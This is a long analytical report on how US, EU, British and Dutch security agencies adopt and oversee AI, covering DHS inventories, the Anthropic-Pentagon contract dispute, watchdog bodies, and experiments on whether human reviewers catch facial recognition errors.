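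FedScoop, a news site about government technology, asked 28 agencies what they had done by the deadline and reported the results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 high-impact uses and withdrawn or retired four others. The Department of Labor said it had paused or ended any use that fell short. DHS had published nothing. A partial government shutdown had limited its work for more than 50 days, which partly excuses the delay, but the department had known about the deadline for a year.

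Agencies seldom needed waivers, because the rule offered easier ways out.

| Way out | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the safeguards | The tool stays under the rule | Veterans Affairs, for 90 uses |
| Retire the tool | The rule no longer applies | ICE's Hurricane Score |
| Obtain a waiver | The agency skips a safeguard and says so | One Energy Department tool |
| Reclassify the tool as not high-impact | The safeguards become optional | Two Energy Department uses of Microsoft's Copilot |
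| Return the tool to "pilot" status | Safeguards apply only "where practicable" | ICE's licence plate reader |

A waiver requires an official to state publicly that the agency cannot manage without the tool. Reclassifying the tool can take much less explanation, and is sometimes correct, since software that drafts memos probably shouldn't face the same tests as a tool for deciding whom to detain.

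### How Homeland Security counts its own AI

DHS often exempts AI uses that are presumed to be high-impact. Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 238 entries in the January inventory, of which 86 were for law enforcement. CBP had 83 entries and ICE had 51, almost double ICE's 2024 total. FedScoop looked only at active uses and found 51 that DHS called high-impact, 108 that it did not, and 46 that were presumed high-impact but that officials had exempted. DHS therefore exempted nearly half of the 97 active uses that it either called high-impact or had to presume were.

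DHS argues that these tools support decisions without being a principal basis for them. ELITE, a tool from Palantir, helps ICE officers extract information from records such as warrants. DHS says it only produces tidied-up addresses, which do not determine what happens to anyone. That is a fair description of the software's output, but ICE wants the addresses so it can find people, and an outdated one could send officers to the wrong family's door.

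Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* raises a similar objection to the department's 2024 inventory. It points out that "a principal basis" for a decision has to be an important factor but need not be the main one. DHS seemed to exclude a tool from the category whenever a person reviewed its output. For example, CBP exempted a system that spots people crossing the border because an agent looks at the result before acting. Human review is supposed to be one safeguard among several, but here it became the reason for omitting the others. It is a poor substitute for them if reviewers tend to accept the system's output.

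This habit predates the current administration. The Biden administration's 2024 inventory classed 39 of 158 active uses (25 per cent) as affecting rights or safety. In January 2026 the figure was 51 of 205, also 25 per cent. The definitions are not identical, but the share of tools under the stricter rules stayed about the same despite the change of government that probably ended the facial recognition directive.

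DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. Most high-impact entries now had their safeguards filled in, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). It remains unclear whether ICE completed Mobile Fortify's impact assessment by April. If it did not, the rule required it to stop using the app.

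Some of the other changes made the inventory less informative. CBP downgraded an identity tool for travellers from high-impact without giving a reason, and deleted the safeguard details it had published. ICE moved its licence plate reader back to the pilot stage, although the department had listed the tool as operational since September 2025. It also erased the tool's safeguard fields, which had all been marked "in-progress". Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices only if they are limited in scale and duration, so the pilot label alone should not have exempted the tool.

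Other changes were improvements. DHS reclassified a TSA screening tool as high-impact and described its safeguards, though it said an appeal process did not apply. ICE disclosed that a translation tool for immigration interviews had been running since June 2025, although the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. DHS now classifies the translation tool as high-impact. It appears to be the tool that the critics in Just Security said DHS had wrongly exempted in 2024.

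ICE also retired two high-impact tools. One was the Hurricane Score, which since 2019 had rated immigrants from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that it had not helped in the way ICE intended. The deadline may also have contributed, by making a tool of doubtful value more trouble to keep. ICE gave up the tool after seven years, while under heavy pressure to deport people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that such prediction tools can only spread.

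### What an inventory can't show

Agencies compile their own inventories, which can be incomplete. In February 2025, DHS's inspector general found that the department had initially left 66 uses out of its reporting, including ICE's facial recognition system. The inventory does not cover the department's intelligence office because separate rules for national security systems apply to it.

A complete entry may still be uninformative. In the 2024 inventory, CBP used the same paragraph for every rights- or safety-impacting tool that had no extension, stating that it had identified and mitigated the risks and that details "may be law enforcement sensitive". One of these tools was CBP One, a public phone app for asylum seekers. DHS had explained the app's workings at length in a privacy assessment a few months earlier.

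A field marked "complete" shows only that someone at the agency filled it in. An outsider would need the assessment itself, the dates and any test results to learn when the work was done, whether the assessment was any good, and whether anyone changed the tool as a result. GAO's work at airports suggests what such checking would add. CBP had a written rule that partners must post privacy signs, but inspectors who walked to the gates found that some had not.

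Inventories are more useful for tracking changes. Because DHS has to publish them repeatedly, readers could compare the January and July versions and notice the downgrades and deleted fields. Even an agency that treats the form as a nuisance may accidentally disclose useful information.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU has put its conditions on security AI into legislation, the AI Act. Jones and Lanneau of Statewatch argue that the Act gives police and migration authorities exceptions so broad that it does little to restrain them. They list several:

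- Authorities may use mass biometric surveillance, AI risk assessments and emotion recognition for immigration, asylum and border control.
- Large EU databases and information systems were exempt until 2030 in the version that Jones and Lanneau analysed in April 2025.
- Companies that provide high-risk systems can assess for themselves whether the safeguards apply.
- Authorities may keep much of their testing and use of security AI secret.
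- The protections do not cover people outside the EU, although some of the EU's own systems are designed to screen them.

Self-assessment has the same weakness as the American "principal basis" test, because the people who would have to do the extra work decide whether it is necessary. In the EU, the provider decides, and it also has a commercial interest in selling the product.

The Act justifies some of its exceptions by urgency and emergency. Jones and Lanneau object that this assumes some AI systems are powerful enough to protect society from exceptional threats, which they doubt. Their objection is too strong, because an emergency exception can make sense for a tool that is merely useful, such as software that searches hours of video for a kidnapped child, if normal approval would take too long. The better objection is that an exemption for a whole database also applies outside emergencies.

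Police also have a reasonable argument for some secrecy, because suspects may be able to avoid tools they know the police use. But the CBP example shows that agencies can use this argument to justify too much secrecy. A regulator with access to the confidential details could oversee the police while keeping investigative methods secret, but Jones and Lanneau think the Act also restricts independent supervisors' powers.

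The exceptions came from police and government pressure, not from a belief among lawmakers that security AI was unstoppable. European police chiefs publicly asked for specific exemptions in May 2022, and EU governments, notably France, worked to weaken the safeguards. The police group whose lobbying Jones and Lanneau documented also claimed to have influenced how the Act defines AI, which systems it classifies as high-risk and what it says about remote biometric identification. Police and governments probably would not have spent years trying to change a law they expected to have no effect.

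The AI Act's conditions are harder to remove than the American directive was, because they are in a statute that no interior minister can withdraw by taking down a web page. The exceptions are harder to remove too, but a court could strike down any that violate the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights without waiting for lawmakers to amend the Act. Jones and Lanneau expect years of litigation over whether some of them do.

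## Strategy papers and interviews: AI in intelligence agencies

The US Department of Homeland Security has to publish an inventory of its AI, but the inventory leaves out the department's intelligence office. The intelligence agencies are more secretive. They classify their contracts, judges rule on their surveillance in closed courts, and inspectors often write one report for ministers and a shorter one for the public. The rules on AI can also be secret. In June 2026, President Trump ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster and gave officials 90 days to write a classified annex.

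The public can read strategy papers, a few interviews with staff, some findings by overseers, and court papers from rare disputes. Strategy papers show how leaders justify AI, but not what their agencies bought. Staff may admit doubts in an interview, but secrecy laws limit what they can describe. Court papers are the best source on contract terms, but a supplier that accepts an agency's terms has no reason to sue, so the disputes we know about are probably unusual.

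### Adversaries will use AI, so we must

Leaders of intelligence agencies often argue that their agencies must use AI because their adversaries will. They treat the adversary's adoption as inevitable, but think their own agency could refuse and that refusing would be dangerous. If the adversary reasons the same way, each side's purchases confirm the other's forecast, as with the companies racing to build AGI.

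The best-known official version comes from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a 15-member panel that the US Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it. Its members included executives from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle, which all sell computing services to the government. The commission's final report, published in March 2021, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. It called for the defence department and the intelligence agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2025.

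A rival's progress is a reason to hurry, but an agency still has to decide how much delay is too much. Suppose an impact assessment takes two months. If the tool has a useful life of four years, the wait takes up about 4 per cent of it. If the agency replaces its AI model every six months and repeats the assessment each time, the wait takes up a third of each model's useful life. Officials who want the newest models at once therefore have a point, although they could assess each use once and test new models more briefly.

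The argument also does little to show which uses are justified. An agency may need AI to detect a rival's automated cyberattacks, but a rival's use of AI to watch its own citizens gives a democratic agency no reason to do the same. The commissioners wanted AI at every stage of intelligence work, from collection to analysis. To support that, they also needed evidence that AI would do each job better.

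The commissioners recommended more conditions on the use of AI, including risk and impact assessments for systems that affect Americans, third-party testing, and a stronger Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB). They were sure that China would use AI, yet they wanted tighter oversight at home. This is the opposite of what we would expect if, as suspected, assumptions of inevitability led to weaker conditions.

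Outsiders can rarely check the claim about the rival because the evidence is usually secret, and the claim can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour, but satellite photographs later showed that the United States was ahead. Intelligence agencies also have a conflict of interest, since they assess the rival's AI and receive money and powers if the assessment is alarming.

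British intelligence officials make a similar case in their foreword to Carter, Harland and Babuta's *Communicating trust and uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence*. They want to keep exploiting AI in an "increasingly contested and volatile world". They also say AI helps analysts make sense of an ever-growing volume of material. This workload explanation would hold even if no other country had AI.

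### The safeguards of 2024

President Joe Biden cited competition with rivals to justify both adopting AI and setting safeguards. In October 2024 he signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (NSM-25). Officials told reporters that they wanted to counter military use of AI by adversaries such as China while keeping the public's trust, according to AFP's *US unveils national security memorandum on AI* (2024).

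The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set out the detailed rules. It covered AI in "national security systems", the computer systems used for intelligence and military command, which the civilian AI rules do not govern.

The framework banned nine kinds of use. Some bans added little to existing law, because they applied only to "unlawfully" suppressing free speech or "unlawfully" disadvantaging people by race, sex or religion. Others were real restrictions. Agencies could not use AI to make the final decision on someone's immigration status, to infer a person's religion or politics from biometric data alone, or to read people's emotions without a lawful and justified reason. They could not circulate intelligence reports based only on AI output without clearly warning readers. A human had to remain involved in actions critical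 to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

High-impact uses were allowed under conditions. They included labelling someone a suspected terrorist and identifying people in real time from biometrics alone. Before such a use, an agency had to:

- write a risk and impact assessment, including the ways the system might fail;
- show that AI was better suited to the task than alternative methods;
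- test the system in realistic conditions;
- look for differences in performance between demographic groups;
- train operators and guard against automation bias.

If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use the system. The duty to compare AI with other methods is especially relevant because officials who assume adoption is coming have no reason to make that comparison.

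The framework was weaker on outside checks. It required an independent evaluation only "to the extent practicable", and the evaluator could be the agency's own chief AI officer. Agencies sent their annual inventories of high-impact uses to the president's national security adviser. Chief AI officers could waive a safeguard for up to a year and renew the waiver, and the public would learn only the number of waivers.

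Agencies had 180 days, until late April 2025, to begin following these practices. Trump had returned to office three months before that deadline, and he left the memorandum in place until 5 June 2026. The inventories were not public, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many assessments the agencies had completed by then.

### What replaced them

Trump revoked NSM-25 "and associated guidance" in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). That guidance almost certainly includes the framework written to carry out NSM-25. Trump complained that earlier administrations had "imposed undue bureaucracy" that slowed adoption while competitors kept deploying AI. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that the Biden memorandum burdened AI with "ideological mandates" and left the military dependent on single suppliers.

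| | October 2024 framework | June 2026 memorandum |
|---|---|---|
| Banned uses | Nine listed uses | Censoring free speech, embedding ideological bias, unauthorised or unlawful surveillance |
| Checks before use | Impact assessment and testing for high-impact uses | Testing; other requirements left to later policy |
| Comparison with methods other than AI | Required for high-impact uses | Not required |
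| Waivers | Excuse an agency from a safeguard for up to a year | Let an agency keep a supplier that breaks the memorandum's policy for up to a year |
| Suppliers | Agencies must find out about the data behind a system | No company may be able to disable or materially change a system without government approval |

Critics and supporters of AI safeguards have read the new memorandum differently. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC accuses the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights. But in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026), Klare sees the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week as signs of a "more cautious, custodial stance" than Trump took in 2025.

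Klare is right that Trump wants control over AI. Trump told agencies to make their systems reliable and controllable, and commanders remain accountable for lawful use. But much of this control concerns suppliers and technical failures, whereas the 2024 framework also protected people an agency might wrongly identify or label. Officials had until 3 September 2026 to write a new governance policy that matched the civilian rules "to the extent appropriate". They could have used it to restore impact assessments, but Trump did not tell them to publish it. By the definitions used so far, he abandoned the 2024 conditions and promised others.

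Biden and Trump both argued that adversaries were using AI, but Biden attached conditions to its use and Trump removed them. That shared argument therefore can't explain the change. The two administrations differed in how they judged the drawbacks of the safeguards. Trump also criticised competitors for using AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties, which would be an equally good reason to keep strict rules at home.

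### Ten professionals in the Netherlands

Strategy papers give the views of leaders, and interviews can show whether people lower down share them. For *Friend and foe* (2026), an article in *Criminology & Criminal Justice*, Veraart and Eski studied ten professionals working in and around Dutch intelligence and security, and analysed documents. They focused on the AIVD, the Netherlands' civilian intelligence and security service, and on how agencies work together to deal with hybrid threats, meaning hostile acts short of war, such as sabotage and disinformation.

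The professionals regarded AI as both operationally indispensable and inherently risky. They thought it made analysis more precise but also introduced bias and made it harder to be sure what they knew. So they used it cautiously, relying on legal safeguards, human oversight and small experiments. Veraart and Eski call this in-between position "liminality".

These professionals seem to feel that they have a good deal of choice about how quickly and under what conditions to use AI, but much less about whether to use it. This may be a judgement about workload and benefit rather than a claim of inevitability. A professional may call a tool indispensable after seeing it handle more data than anyone could read, and poor results could overturn that judgement. A professional who expected to keep the tool however badly it performed would be making an inevitability claim. Asking what result would make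 them stop using it would help to distinguish the two.

The AIVD's own publications are more sweeping. *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie*, which it published in December 2024 with the military intelligence service (MIVD) and the national counterterrorism coordinator (NCTV), states that AI will fundamentally change society, as electricity, the combustion engine and the computer did. The agencies were analysing threats to the Netherlands, so they had good reason to consider what other people would do with AI, but their forecast about society does not settle which tools the AIVD should use.

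Ten interviewees are too few to represent a service, and some of them worked outside it. People who agree to talk to researchers may also be more reflective than their colleagues, or more eager to make their employer look responsible. But the interviewees' caution goes against the idea that people who consider AI unavoidable stop caring about safeguards.

It is unclear whether the safeguards work. In 2026 the Dutch intelligence watchdog, the CTIVD, reported on how the AIVD and MIVD handle bulk datasets, which are large collections of data mostly about people the services aren't investigating. According to Bits of Freedom's *Dutch secret services AIVD en MIVD still haven’t gotten their processes in* (2026), the watchdog found that the services were breaking the law. Too many staff had access to too much data, and the services kept it too long and used it for purposes they shouldn't have. The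 watchdog, which had found similar problems before, made 13 recommendations.

Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, campaigns against these powers, but the findings it describes come from the watchdog. They concern data handling rather than AI itself. However, the professionals in the study relied on legal safeguards to keep AI acceptable, and AI makes this kind of data easier to search. The lapses began before the current enthusiasm for AI, so weak internal administration explains them better than any belief about the future.

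### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most detailed public evidence about a contract comes from a dispute between the US defence department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

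Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers but still prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives most of the dates and quotes the appeal court's opinion at length.

| 2026 | What happened |
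|---|---|
| January | Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, orders "any lawful use" wording in the department's AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, three days to accept |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Claude a supply chain risk |
| 6 March | The department orders its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
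| 3 June | Hegseth declines to reconsider |
| 27 August | A federal judge in California overturns a separate designation made under another law |
| 25 September | An appeals court in Washington upholds the March decision by two votes to one |

The department argued that it could not depend on a supplier that might interfere with its operations. Emil Michael, a senior official, pointed out that Anthropic could change the model's guardrails and weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael wrote that the episode raised "material doubts" about whether the company would disable its software.

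Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote "kill switch", and suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Amodei had explained the two prohibitions in a public statement in February. He said that today's AI was not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that the law had not caught up with AI's ability to carry out mass surveillance by combining scattered data about people. If he is right about the law, a promise to stay within it does not rule out such surveillance.

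Both sides had a serious point. A commander can't plan around a tool that its maker may withdraw, and voters can remove a president but not a company's board. But companies normally decide what they are willing to sell. If the department only wanted a supplier without these limits, it could have ended the contract. The designation also stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

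The appeals court's majority read the 2018 law on supply chain risk broadly. The law covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and the judges held that good motives make no difference. They accepted that Anthropic might have no kill switch, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. They also held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining each contractor's use of Claude, and they rejected Anthropic's claim that the department had punished it for its views on AI safety.

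Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she thought it was aimed at deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces its restrictions. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

The California judge had reached a very different view of the other designation, finding no meaningful threat to national security and calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Both rulings can stand because they apply different laws, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with the Californian reading of the narrower law. In practice, Claude remains excluded. In October 2026 Anthropic was considering a further appeal, and the litigation may take years.

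The case is evidence against the idea that agencies can't do without a particular AI product once they have started using it. Within a week of a failed negotiation, the department decided to give up one of the most capable models available. But it did not give up the uses it had for such models, and in May 2026 it announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks. Anthropic was therefore in much the same position as Glover's weapons scientist, whose refusal only changes who does the work. As a side effect, the lawsuit made public the department's reasons and the terms it had demanded.

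Conditions that depend on the seller are also fragile. Anthropic had already relaxed some of its terms for the government, much as Amazon narrowed its pause on facial recognition, and the government could buy from another company. If Congress banned mass surveillance of Americans with AI, the ban would apply to every agency, whichever model it used.

Two days after Hegseth refused to reconsider, Trump turned the department's position into general policy. In NSPM-11 he told agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* points out that a company could not withdraw a deployed model even over safety concerns. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, unless they grant a temporary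 exception.

This has some merit as a purchasing rule. A similar clause would have protected Collin County from unwanted changes to its Flock cameras. But it protects only the buyer. A supplier's ability to object was a small extra safeguard for the people an agency watches, and the new policy removes much of it.

### Who checks the agencies

Intelligence agencies do not publish contracts or inventories, so their oversight depends heavily on a few people with security clearances. In the United States, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) is supposed to have five members, from both parties, and needs three for a quorum. Trump removed its Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one Republican, Beth Williams. Without a quorum, the board cannot open or close projects, though staff can continue work approved earlier, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

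Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and in May 2025 a judge ruled that the firings were illegal (Nextgov, *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body*, 2025). An appeals court suspended that ruling six weeks later (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The Supreme Court has since decided in another case that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. This makes it harder for the two men to win. Their case was still undecided in mid-November 2026, when James urged the appeals court to protect the board (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

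The board's staff still publish reports, including one in April 2026 on Section 702, the law that lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad without a warrant. The agencies sometimes collect Americans' messages too, and analysts can search for these. The staff found that the programme was valuable and that recent reforms had improved compliance, but they worried that the FBI might be searching for Americans too rarely. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) cites FBI figures of over 57,000 searches in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025.

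Critics at the ACLU and elsewhere dismissed the report as the work of one member who supports the administration. The board answered that its staff reports follow rules that a full board adopted in October 2024. The same staff criticised the homeland security department in 2025 for its silence about the facial recognition directive, so they do not simply repeat the administration's views. But a board with one member can't publish a dissent, and the staff can't begin an investigation of a new AI tool until the board has a quorum again. The 2021 commissioners had wanted this board to do more to oversee AI.

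Other information arrives late. *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in late November the government had still not released a court ruling on Section 702, although Congress was considering whether to renew the law.

Britain's system is in better shape. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, leads an office, IPCO, that oversees more than 600 public bodies, including the intelligence services and police. Its judicial commissioners approve the use of intrusive powers and inspect it afterwards, according to Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 16th December 2025* (2025). Computer Weekly reported that nine of these commissioners can call on a panel of six technical experts chaired by Dame Muffy Calder, a computer scientist with a background in AI. That spring, IPCO (2025) also published two documents on the use of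 AI with investigatory powers.

IPCO oversees powers such as interception, so it is best placed to ask whether an agency collected data lawfully. An AI system that analyses the data afterwards may raise different questions, such as how often it wrongly marks someone as a threat. Six experts covering 600 organisations could look closely at only a few such systems a year.

Even a well-staffed overseer relies on agencies to tell the truth. In July 2026 IPCO published the findings of its *Investigation into the provision of false evidence to the High Court* (2026). The security service MI5 had misled two courts about an informant known as Agent X, including the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against the intelligence services. IPCO gave a closed version of the findings to the prime minister, the home secretary and the courts and released an open version to the public, according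 to its *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026). The case did not involve AI, but judges and inspectors who ask an agency how accurate its AI is will usually have to rely on the agency's own answer.

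## Experiments: whether human review catches the machine's errors

An intelligence agency can keep an AI system's error rate secret, but psychologists can still test how well people notice a machine's errors by giving them tasks with known answers. The results matter to every security agency because human review is the safeguard agencies offer most readily. It requires no outside inspector or published paperwork, and it leaves decisions with the agency's own staff. British police and the US Department of Homeland Security both rely on it, and the department has treated it as a reason to skip other safeguards. If reviewers miss most errors, an agency can carry out the reviews faithfully and still protect hardly anyone.

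### How reviewers go wrong

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research on people who work with machines and describes two kinds of mistake that automation bias causes. People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, as when an officer stops an innocent passer-by after a false alert. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine did not flag, as when an officer overlooks a wanted man because no alert appeared. Requiring officers to check every alert does not prevent errors of omission, because in those cases there is no alert to check.

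Selective adherence means accepting a machine's advice when it fits what one already believes and discounting it when it doesn't. A reviewer who does this may look independent because they reject plenty of advice, but they will still accept errors that match their prejudices.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran experiments in the Netherlands to test whether people defer too readily to algorithms, and whether they follow advice more often when it matches a stereotype, which is called selective adherence. They showed people a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. People did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. In another experiment, they were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher came from a negatively stereotyped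 ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the test with civil servants. They suggested that a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system had made Dutch officials more alert to bias. If so, officials can learn to resist selective adherence.

### Dutch police and the escape route

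Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, ran a similar test with police. They sent an online survey to about 400 Dutch officers with street experience, and 124 completed enough of it to be included. The officers read up to three scenarios (a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose which of two locations they would go to in order to help close off the area. A mock AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two.

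Interviews with other officers had established which place police would expect. Cash machine robbers, for example, almost always flee by motorway. The researchers randomly varied whether the AI recommended the expected place and whether it included a short explanation.

Officers rated their trust in the advice from 1 to 7. They trusted unexpected advice about 0.38 points less than expected advice, a statistically significant difference. Explanations had no significant effect, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest one. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28 per cent higher odds of following the advice.

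Selten and his co-authors overstate their finding when they conclude that officers "only trust AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought". Average trust in unexpected, unexplained advice was 4.73, well above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 5.26 for expected advice. By the study's estimates, a gap of 0.38 points would change the odds of following the advice by only about 10 per cent.

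The experiment also can't show whether officers catch errors, because neither place was the wrong answer. An officer who resisted the AI was trusting a hunch, which could have been worse than the advice. The researchers included a group that received no advice but left it out of the analysis, so we don't know how much the advice changed officers' choices. Still, the results give good reason to worry, because if a crime prediction program learns from records of biased policing, its errors will tend to match the hunches of the officers who review it.

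Agencies often propose explanations as a remedy, but the evidence that they work is poor. In *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025), researchers gave retired police officers and members of the public a crime prediction system with written explanations, visual ones or both. The combination increased the officers' trust but did not improve their decisions. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (2025), which shares two authors with that study, argues that the value of an explanation depends on the user, the task and the organisation. An explanation helps most when it makes the answer easy to check, and otherwise it may just make a wrong answer more persuasive.

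### Comparing two faces

Face matching is easier to study because each comparison has a right answer. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343. Each volunteer judged 12 difficult pairs of photographs on a seven-point scale, from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same.

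A control group saw no labels. The others saw each pair labeled "same person" or "different people", and the researchers told them that either a computer or a human had chosen the label. Each pair had one label in half of the questionnaires and the opposite label in the other half, so only half the labels were right.

| Label on the pair | Different people wrongly judged the same | Same person correctly recognised |
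|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The volunteers caught about three-quarters of the false "same person" labels. They would have judged about four-fifths of these cases correctly with no label.

Howard and his colleagues wanted to know whether the labels distracted people or biased them. They used signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell two things apart (sensitivity) from how much evidence they demand before saying yes (the criterion). Both can be calculated from the percentages in the table:

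- Sensitivity = z(correct matches) − z(false matches)
- Criterion = −½ × [z(correct matches) + z(false matches)]

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. Sensitivity was 1.24 with the "same" label and 1.38 with the "different" label, a difference that could be due to chance. The criterion clearly rose, from 0.05 to 0.27. So the label mainly changed how alike two faces had to look before a volunteer called them a match, much as police can change the threshold in the software. Labels from a computer and from a human had almost the same effect, even though more volunteers distrusted other people's judgement than a computer's.

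The same percentages give an estimate of what a reviewer adds. In the earlier example based on tests of the Essex Police software, 18 alerts were right and 18 were wrong. If officers judged these alerts the way the volunteers judged pairs labelled "same person", they would accept about 13 of the right ones and four or five of the wrong ones. About three in four of their stops would be correct, instead of one in two, but they would let about five wanted people go.

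The Metropolitan Police's cameras are now much more accurate than that, with ten errors in 2,077 alerts in 2024–25. Reviewers with the volunteers' skill would prevent seven or eight wrong stops but also reject nearly 580 correct alerts. Real officers should do better, since the researchers chose unusually hard pairs. But people who work with a very accurate system are usually right to accept its answer, and the habit of accepting it makes the rare error harder to catch.

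Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that people did better with a simulated face recognition system than without it, but consistently worse than the system did alone. They often failed to correct its errors, even on pairs of faces that people usually judged correctly, and they overruled many of its correct answers. Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, reports that face recognition can help people spot rare mismatches, such as the occasional traveller with someone else's passport, although it can also bias them.

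A reviewer helps most when they make different mistakes from the machine, but with faces they often make the same ones. "Humans and AI usually see face similarity" alike, according to the researcher Abbasi in the Lucy Family Institute for Data & Society's *Is AI better at recognizing faces than you are?* A false match is, almost by definition, a picture of someone who looks like the suspect, so an officer who compares the two pictures may be fooled for the same reason as the software.

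Evidence unrelated to the face is a much better check. In July 2025 police arrested Angela Lipps at her home in Tennessee for bank fraud in North Dakota, after facial recognition software picked her out. She spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges. She had proof that she was in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, and Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, argues that an ordinary investigation would have found it before the arrest. A rule that only requires an officer to look at the match would not have helped her much.

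### Six trials in London

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex studied reviewers working with real alerts. The Metropolitan Police ran ten trials of live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019, and Fussey and Murray observed the last six, mostly from the control room where officers assessed the alerts. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (2019) lists what happened to each alert, which gives the following totals.

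| Trial | Alerts analysed | Rejected by officers | People stopped | Correct matches among those stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, June 2018 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, July 2018 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Romford, January 2019 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Romford, February 2019 | 15 | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 22 | 8 |

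Officers accepted 26 of the 42 alerts and tried to stop the people flagged, but four disappeared into the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, 14 were not the person on the watchlist.

In Stratford, officers accepted all five alerts, sometimes immediately, and all five were wrong. Nobody rejected an alert until about halfway through the third trial. In the last four trials, officers rejected 16 of 37 alerts, and eight of the 17 people they stopped were correct matches. Fussey and Murray saw the officers grow more confident in their own judgement, so practice probably helped, but it is hard to say how much because the locations, watchlists and equipment also changed between trials.

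Every briefing told officers that an alert alone did not establish anyone's identity, but an officer at one briefing said the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". The researchers describe a "presumption to intervene". Control room staff sometimes radioed a description to colleagues in the street while still deciding whether the match was credible, and each time officers tried to stop the person. At one trial, the policy was to intervene when staff disagreed.

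In the last trial, officers in the street carried devices that showed them the alerts too, along with possible matches that scored below the system's threshold. They never rejected a control room decision to stop someone, but they often overruled decisions not to. Street officers made the decisive choice at least five times. Two of these choices led to the arrest of wanted people, and the other three were wrong.

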